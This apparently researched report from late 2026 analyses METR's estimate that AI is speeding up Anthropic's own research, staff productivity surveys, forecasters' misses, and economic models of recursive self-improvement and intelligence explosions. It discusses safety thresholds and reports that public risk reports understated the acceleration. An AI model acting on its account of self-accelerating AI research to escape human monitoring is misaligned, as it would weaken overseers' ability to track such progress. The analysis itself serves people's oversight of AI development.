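METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, which contributed to progress both before and after the acceleration, but it did not grow faster than before. METR's statement does not rule out that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments.

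METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic has averaged 1.9 times its old pace since October 2025, an increase of 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, and Anthropic would progress at 1.18 times its old pace without that help. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. METR did not publish this estimate, which depends on one reading of the 80%. The 80% also describes October 2026 rather than the whole period, and using METR's overall figure of 2 for that month gives about 1.7.

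The result is more sensitive to the two inputs than to such details. The table repeats the calculation for several values from METR's range.

| Measured acceleration | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.49 | 2.10 | 2.9 |

These numbers estimate the realised speed-up, which is the denominator of the overhang. They may be a little low, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the reference period. If that help made them 10% faster, the 1.6 would become nearly 1.8. An outsider who takes the 1.9 itself as AI's contribution would probably overestimate the speed-up and so underestimate the overhang.

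The 80% is the weakest part of the calculation. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling the research staff alone would raise the pace by a factor of 1.46, leaving a factor of only 1.3 for AI. But Anthropic was also hiring during the reference period, and some growth in staff may be needed just to keep progress steady as ideas become harder to find. METR saw the company's headcount data and still settled on 80%, so it presumably judged that hiring explained much less.

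A company could also go faster by moving chips and people from safety research to capabilities work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. There is no sign that such a shift happened, but it is one of the causes that readers cannot rule out.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to leave some ideas untried because turning an idea into an experiment took a day or two of work, and that with AI they now test many more. METR understands that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. This is consistent with tests in which research agents were good at getting experiments to run but bad at deciding what to do when experiments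 failed.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains from AI than the benchmark trend would suggest. In an internal survey in February 2026, the median researcher thought Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The Decoder reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate for Mythos Preview was four times as productive. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes this as double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

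METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence. It comes from informal emoji polls in the company's Slack chat. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 12 with no extra computing power would make R&D almost 4 times as fast. For AI to speed up R&D by a factor of 1.6, the uplift would only need to be about 2.4.

Staff could be overestimating, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true uplift at about 1.6 when staff surveyed about Mythos Preview said 4. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most and forgetting the rest of their week. Timing explains some of the gap too, because a model that finished training in September or October can hardly have improved the models METR scored. It helps build the next ones. If the October answers are even half right, scores should rise faster still in 2027.

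Better measurements of uplift are hard to get. In February, METR (2026) described a second trial with software developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones. The measured speed-up for the new group was about 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. But METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the trial missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. As people come to depend more on AI, fewer of them will agree to work without it for an experiment.

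### Code, research and system cards

Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before it launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic says its engineers now ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though Kwa infers from the volume of code that researchers' uplift is above 2.

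A newer measure covers research as a whole. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which is a reason for caution. Even if they rated each task fairly, the percentage would depend on how they divided the work into tasks and weighted each task.

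A rise in Claude's share of the work from 1% to 26% in six months is a dramatic change in how a company works, but for now it has only a moderate effect on speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the staff would get 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much done. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make R&D about 18% faster. So if AI really multiplies the pace by 1.6, much of the gain must come from help with work that people still lead.

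Anthropic compares its speed-up with a threshold of 2. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version said this with less certainty, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. System cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, have since given increasing estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

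"At least 1.5" allows for a higher number, and the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from better data on the same trend, so these figures don't show that the speed-up grew from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks. Whether a company has crossed the threshold also depends on whether the threshold counts total acceleration or only AI's part of it. METR's estimate of total acceleration is close to 2, but AI's part is probably below 2 if other causes contributed a fifth of the increase. A company could choose whichever definition keeps it below its own threshold, so the definition should be fixed in advance.

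Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate these figures. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors like a company that is speeding up. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, which makes a high number awkward. In his statement of 5 November, carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The most useful addition would be a separate estimate of AI's contribution, with the method described in enough detail for others to repeat it.

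### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so evidence about its main rivals comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says it has reached its research-intern milestone and, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that it is "making strong progress" towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher. Those claims are about what its agents can do and don't show how much faster its models are improving. A company could reach both milestones without any acceleration if progress were getting harder as quickly as its agents improved.

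Google DeepMind's claims are more precise but much narrower. The savings it reports from AlphaEvolve come from one system working on particular problems, so their sum is a lower limit on how much AI helps Google's research and is almost no use for estimating the total. Google's researchers also use AI for ordinary coding, which probably matters more.

Anthropic's 1.9 may not apply to all three companies. Anthropic started from a slower trend and has concentrated on coding, the work that most helps AI research. But all three compete for the same staff and can copy one another's ways of working, so a large and lasting difference in how well they use AI would be surprising.

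### Why public models look closer to trend

Public models alone give little sign that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. That is about 16 points a year, or 1.1 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the trend since September 2024, which is far below a ratio of 1.9.

That trend was already fast. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. So a public model exactly on trend today improves on its predecessors faster than models did in 2023.

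The two indexes differ partly because Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company, while METR's main estimate follows Anthropic alone. A company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without changing the overall record. Anthropic was behind on Epoch AI's index before Mythos Preview, as Todd points out, so part of its acceleration may have been catching up.

Mythos Preview, for example, represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates placed it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd suspected that the results differed because Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent work and Epoch AI's includes more mathematics. A reader replied that the outside estimates had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. If so, different tests can't explain the discrepancy. The same scores look exceptional compared with earlier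 Claude models but ordinary compared with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Unreleased models account for more of the difference. Mowshowitz says one can still argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that argument fails once internal models are included.

A delay before release hides an acceleration only temporarily. If every model reaches the public four months after employees get it, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one but runs four months late. The public trend looks flatter only while the delay is growing. Suppose a company improves at 1.9 times its old pace, but over a year its delay grows from two months to six. The public then sees only eight months of progress in that year, so the company appears to be improving at only about 1.3 times its old pace. So if Anthropic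 releases models as good as the ones METR studied, public scores for Claude should bend upwards in 2027. If they don't, either Anthropic is holding more back or the 1.9 estimate was too high.

Each measure is incomplete. Epoch AI's index omits unreleased models and any progress by a company that is still behind the leader. Anthropic's index omits what rivals are doing, and the company chooses the tests. Both omit most research that is hard to grade. Revenue avoids the grading problem but has other problems. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company had sped up.

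### Is Anthropic using up an overhang?

Claude's growing role in research could mean that Anthropic is learning to use its models better, which would shrink the overhang. It could also mean that each new model can do more, in which case the overhang may stay the same or grow. Suppose that in February AI made research 1.2 times as fast and could have made it 1.8 times as fast, and that by October those figures were 1.6 and 2.4. The speedup from AI would have grown by a third, but the overhang would be unchanged, because in both months research could have been 1.5 times as fast as it was.

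Much of the evidence suggests that the speed-up comes from new models. Staff reported about twice as much uplift from the best model in October as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which is very little time for an organisation to change its habits. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers that Todd describes, nobody thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, even with three months of work on its scaffold, but one thought Mythos Preview already could.

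The same survey also contains the most direct evidence that insiders believe in an overhang. Four of the 18 thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level colleague after three months of improvements to its scaffold. That would be a valuable fixed-model gain. But these four were a small minority and gave it only even odds, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with them further.

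Anthropic's researchers may also have less than three months with each model. The three unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, so a new one arrived roughly every month or two. A team that needs three months to get the most out of a model will usually have moved to a newer one before it finishes. An overhang could plausibly persist this way even in a company that is trying hard to use its models well. It would be moderate, because much of the work carries over to the next model. For example, the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved with one Claude model tripled the SWE-bench score of the next.

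Anthropic could measure how much it gains from learning to use a model. It knows when each model reached most of its employees, and it gave METR records of code output and spending on AI agents over time. If researchers get far more out of a model in its tenth week than in its first, they are using abilities the model had from the start. If their output jumps when a model arrives and then stays flat until the next one, most of the gain comes from the new model. A better test would be for a few teams to keep an old model for several months while using the newest tools.

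## Have forecasters and researchers underrated this progress?

Several well-informed forecasters underrated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026, but their record looks more like a few related misses than a general bias. A year earlier, some of them had expected faster progress than occurred, and people who use AI at work often overestimate how much it helps them. Whether the recent forecasts were too low also depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, some of the misses were smaller than they appear or didn't happen.

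### The AI Futures Project changed direction twice

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revises its forecasts in public, so its record is unusually easy to check. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then far surpasses the best humans, all in 2027. The group also forecasts two narrower milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a superhuman AI researcher once it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

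| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031, the model's typical date |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029, according to Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The May 2031 date comes from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese trade press. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029 until he moved it to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

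*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. If METR's later estimate of that kind of speed-up is right, the group's earlier view of it was more accurate.

There were good reasons for caution at the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was only about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Other ways of averaging gave results between 58% and 84%. By July 2026, further data had raised their estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development due in 20 months in the scenario would take nearly 27. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were nonetheless on schedule.

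Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates only slightly in their August update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they used figures from a later METR assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

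They also put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which is odd because measured progress had been running behind it. One explanation is that models at a given level of capability help AI research more than the group had assumed. Lifland and colleagues similarly infer that uplift has recently grown by a larger factor with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index than before. If so, forecasters probably underestimated both the achievable speed-up and the realised one. An estimate of the overhang is the achievable speed-up divided by the realised one, so it could have been about right in August even though both numbers were too low.

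The November forecast may be an overreaction, since the METR report influenced it more than anything else. One method used by Lifland and colleagues keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026, and gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But these futures are the most extreme results of a model that gave the present a very low probability, so the model may be wrong in other ways too. The dates are later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Extrapolating from the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group tried to find out why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

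### How large was the miss?

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's forecast looks far too low against an estimate of 1.7.

Greenblatt may still have been nearly right. METR's figure describes October, while a forecast for 2026 could mean the average for the year. If AI's speed-up rose steadily from 1.1 in January to 1.2 in May, then to 1.7 in November, the average over those ten months would be about 1.33, barely above his range. METR's evidence also allows for a smaller speed-up. If Anthropic's overall acceleration is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is about 1.3.

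Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about large software engineering jobs, provides some evidence of underrating that doesn't depend on METR's assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both significantly better than the post's author had expected. The author then raised those expectations, and Opus 4.6 still exceeded them. Two surprises in the same direction suggest that the expectations were too low, whereas one could be ordinary variation between models. The post concerns work that is easy to check, which is also where agents did best in research tests.

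Even for a single model, whether progress looks surprising can depend on the measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so a forecaster who followed that measure would have seen hardly any progress. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader calculated that if 80% horizons kept doubling every 125 days, models would reach month-long tasks in February 2029.

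### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

Many AI researchers already took automated research seriously before the recent acceleration. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

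Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, and computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

We can't infer the whole field's views from these numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only about 14% took part, and researchers who find the subject silly were presumably less likely to spend an hour on it. The team recruited seven participants through their publications on related subjects and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It did look for people with contrary views, but a random sample would probably have included more people who are indifferent to the subject.

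The difference between companies and universities is more informative. Most of the researchers at frontier companies thought that steady improvements would lead to automated AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. All the company researchers said that they regularly discussed self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged this. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

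Both groups had reasons for their views. Company researchers had seen earlier objections proved wrong and could see results before the public did. But they were also more likely to have joined because they believed in rapid progress, and their employers needed to impress investors. Academics had seen decades of broken promises about AI, and peer review rewards criticism.

A year later, there is some support for each side. The speed-up at Anthropic came largely from better help with coding and experiments, much as the company researchers had expected. But 15 of the 25 researchers, sceptics and optimists alike, had distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Agents in the later shadow evaluations showed much the same weakness. The researchers predicted fairly accurately what AI would do first, so if they underrated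 anything, it was probably how soon it would matter.

### People who feel faster than they are

METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence of overestimation. It followed 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

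A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Nate Rush of METR told IBM that the study could not explain why. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, compared a language model to a button that might solve the whole problem. He said people keep pressing it, even with a 1% chance of success, because that is more fun than doing the work.

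The slowdown result quickly went out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer data suggest that recent models do speed developers up materially. METR also now considers the trial's design unreliable, partly because it misses the developers and tasks that AI helps most, and partly because many developers run several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for three hours and completes three tasks, each task took three hours by the clock but only one hour of the developer's time.

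So a sceptic who still cites the 2025 slowdown is underrating current tools. The gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and the measured effect has held up better than the slowdown itself. That gap is a good reason to distrust the claim by Anthropic's staff that AI made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to Infobae, METR noted that employees had put little effort into their answers. The figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the average is 12. The company's February and March surveys gave medians, so their results aren't directly comparable with October's.

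But the figure of 12 would still be large after correcting for an error the size of the one in METR's trial. Dividing by 1.5 leaves 8, which by Greenblatt's rule of thumb is about three times the uplift needed for a speed-up of 1.7. Either staff overestimate AI's help far more than the developers in the trial did, or some of that help has yet to show up in better models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

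Anthropic has also understated progress in its public account of its own research. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in two of the company's risk reports. Both times it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR accepted this conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Its more important objection was that Anthropic considered full automation but overlooked the possibility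 that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. METR thinks this was happening by October.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

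The public wording was literally true if the right number was 1.97. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The difference matters because of Anthropic's own safety rules. By the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

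The flaws in both reports made AI research automation look less advanced than it was. Two reports are too few to show that Anthropic did this deliberately, and its staff surveys overstated the automation. Still, an outsider who relied on the August report would have started from too low a number.

### Old trends, secrecy and saturated tests

Forecasters and researchers probably underrated this progress mostly because they relied on past trends. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points and kept its main estimate at seven months. Over two years, horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and about 116-fold if they double every three and a half. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings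 away. Five doublings would take until mid-2028 at seven months each, but only until spring 2027 at four months each.

Even a careful forecaster notices a change of trend late. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on an index, and then the pace doubles. After two months, the latest model is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After a year, the difference is 15 points. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence will therefore miss the first months of any acceleration. Reacting to every good model would avoid this delay but produce many false alarms.

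In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already begun to look for a better basis for their forecasts than time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They prefer to start from coding uplift, subtract 1 to isolate what AI adds, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2 to 3, for instance, the remainder goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2, so it has doubled twice. This method tracks AI's help to developers directly, but it relies on uplift estimates, which bring back the problem of self-reports.

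Secrecy made it harder to correct these forecasts. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's overall acceleration relies on models that outsiders had never seen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in 2025, 10 expected companies to keep models like these to themselves and four expected public release. Anthropic's leaders were apparently less surprised than outsiders. In his statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish says the company began the project with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

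But forecasters did have some public evidence. Anthropic's August risk report included the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", which is compatible with a speed-up of 1.7. The phrase was vague, however, and the report came out only two days before the AI Futures Project's August update, which left very little time to revise a model. By late September, though, Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who believed company insiders had no reason to be surprised, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Insiders had been reporting uplifts that even METR's later findings don't support, so outsiders were right to discount their claims, although some evidently discounted them too much.

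Saturated tests seem to matter least as a direct cause. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 models had nearly saturated the expanded set too. The same thing happened to the best task-based tests in Anthropic's August report, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before. A saturated test can't measure further progress, but anyone can see that it is saturated and stop trusting it. The greater harm is that people then rely on staff surveys, whose estimates tend to be too high, or on old trends, whose projections have recently been too low.

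### Why this is not a general bias

A general bias would mean that many forecasters using different evidence had forecast too low on many questions. But the recent misses concern one question, how much AI speeds up AI research in 2026, and the evidence against those forecasts comes mainly from one company. The forecasters also borrow from one another, so their errors should count as less than three independent failures. A METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, and Kwa, also at METR, uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb.

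Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) charts when each *AI 2027* author expects AI to beat top human experts. After moving later during 2025, the dates now fall between September 2027 and September 2028. These predictions will soon add to the forecasting record.

In March 2025, Anthropic made a bolder forecast with an earlier deadline. It told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that co-founder Jack Clark still held roughly this view in September 2025. The deadline has not passed, but according to METR, AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers in October 2026. The forecast will probably prove too early, even though Anthropic's research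 sped up more than most outside forecasters expected.

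## How would an overhang change the speed of AI progress?

If a company suddenly used an overhang, its AI progress would speed up at once, but the faster pace might not last. That depends on whether better AI software speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. A standard economic model separates the two effects.

### A model of the feedback loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the model to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, it describes the level of software, A, which is roughly how much useful work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Research effort makes A grow, but with diminishing returns of two kinds. People who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice as much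 progress. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so the same effort yields less as A rises. In symbols:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes the first kind of diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β describes the second kind. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software doubles, unless effort increases.

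When people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. When AI does all of it, better software also increases R, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. The model then sets R = kA, where k is the research effort a company gets from each unit of software. (This k is unrelated to the k in Yudkowsky's reactor.) It depends on how many chips the company gives to research agents and how well it uses them. Replacing R with kA gives:

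g = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As software improves, growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. When growth is steady, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency and describes something closer to a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. AI researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous, but no cleverer. He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The equation also implies that software becomes infinitely good by a definite date if r stays above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because something the model leaves out would stop it first.

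### Two worked cases

Using an overhang means raising k without a new model or more chips. Suppose a company finds a way to get four times as much research effort from the software it already has. The table shows growth in two cases, relative to its rate just before the change. In the first case, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5. In the second, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. The times assume that software was doubling every six months just before the change, which matches Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain each year.

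| Software level since the change | Growth if r = 0.5 | Time taken | Growth if r = 1.2 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0× | 0 | 2.3× | 0 |
| 4× | 1.0× | 9 months | 2.6× | 5 months |
| 16× | 0.5× | 26 months | 3.0× | 9 months |

In the first case, growth doubles, then falls back to its earlier rate once software has improved fourfold. Without the overhang, the same improvement would have taken 17 months, and growth would have halved by then. The company's growth advantage fades, but its software stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by a factor that eventually approaches 4.

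In the second case, growth immediately becomes 2.3 times as fast and keeps speeding up, though slowly at first. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. Without the overhang, the pace would take 6.5 years to reach ten times its original level. With the overhang, it takes about 2.4 years, but by then software would be more than two million times as efficient, so r would probably have fallen long before.

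An overhang changes k, which has no effect on r. The overhang therefore determines how large a jump is and when it happens, while r determines whether the faster pace lasts. A company with a huge overhang and an r below 1 would get a burst of progress that fades. A company with an r above 1 would eventually accelerate even without an overhang, but an overhang would bring the fast progress sooner.

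In this model, the ratio of achievable to realised speed-up is k^λ, so a fourfold rise in k corresponds to an overhang of 2 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. To close an overhang of 1.6, the company would need about 2.6 times as much research effort in the first case and 2.2 times as much in the second.

### Estimates of r

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate r with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down, and r is about 0.6. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up even though each doubling is harder than the last, and r is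 about 1.7.

To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the effort to improve them grew. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
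| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, and the uncertainty range for that field alone is 0.8 to 2.4. The last and crudest estimate divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson think figures like these understate r for modern AI. Better scaffolds and prompts multiply the gains from better training, which could as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess for the current r is therefore between 1 and 4.

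They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the supply of computing hardware stops growing. All the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year, and some of those gains may have depended on that growth. Researchers may also have found new easy ideas each time they trained larger models, which they couldn't do with a fixed supply of chips.

Another objection is that the number of researchers is only a rough measure of research effort. If researchers also had better tools every year, effort grew faster than their number, and the true r is lower than estimated. The true r is higher if newcomers were less able on average. Most of the estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to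 what software can do with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability.

Software could improve very quickly for a year even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson guess that software might double every month or two when AI first does all the research. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, the first doubling takes 30 days, the second 19 and the third 12.

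A newer paper supports the higher values. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the earlier report.

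The historical estimates lean towards an r above 1. But the correction for fixed hardware is a guess, and it's large enough that r could end up above or below 1. So nobody yet knows which of the two worked cases is closer to the truth.

### Is today's feedback strong enough?

The estimates above apply once AI does all the research, but according to METR's November 2026 assessment, AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's feedback could keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or chips. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR.

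Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **Returns to research.** This is r, which they set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
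- **The effect of capability on research effort.** The product is above 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

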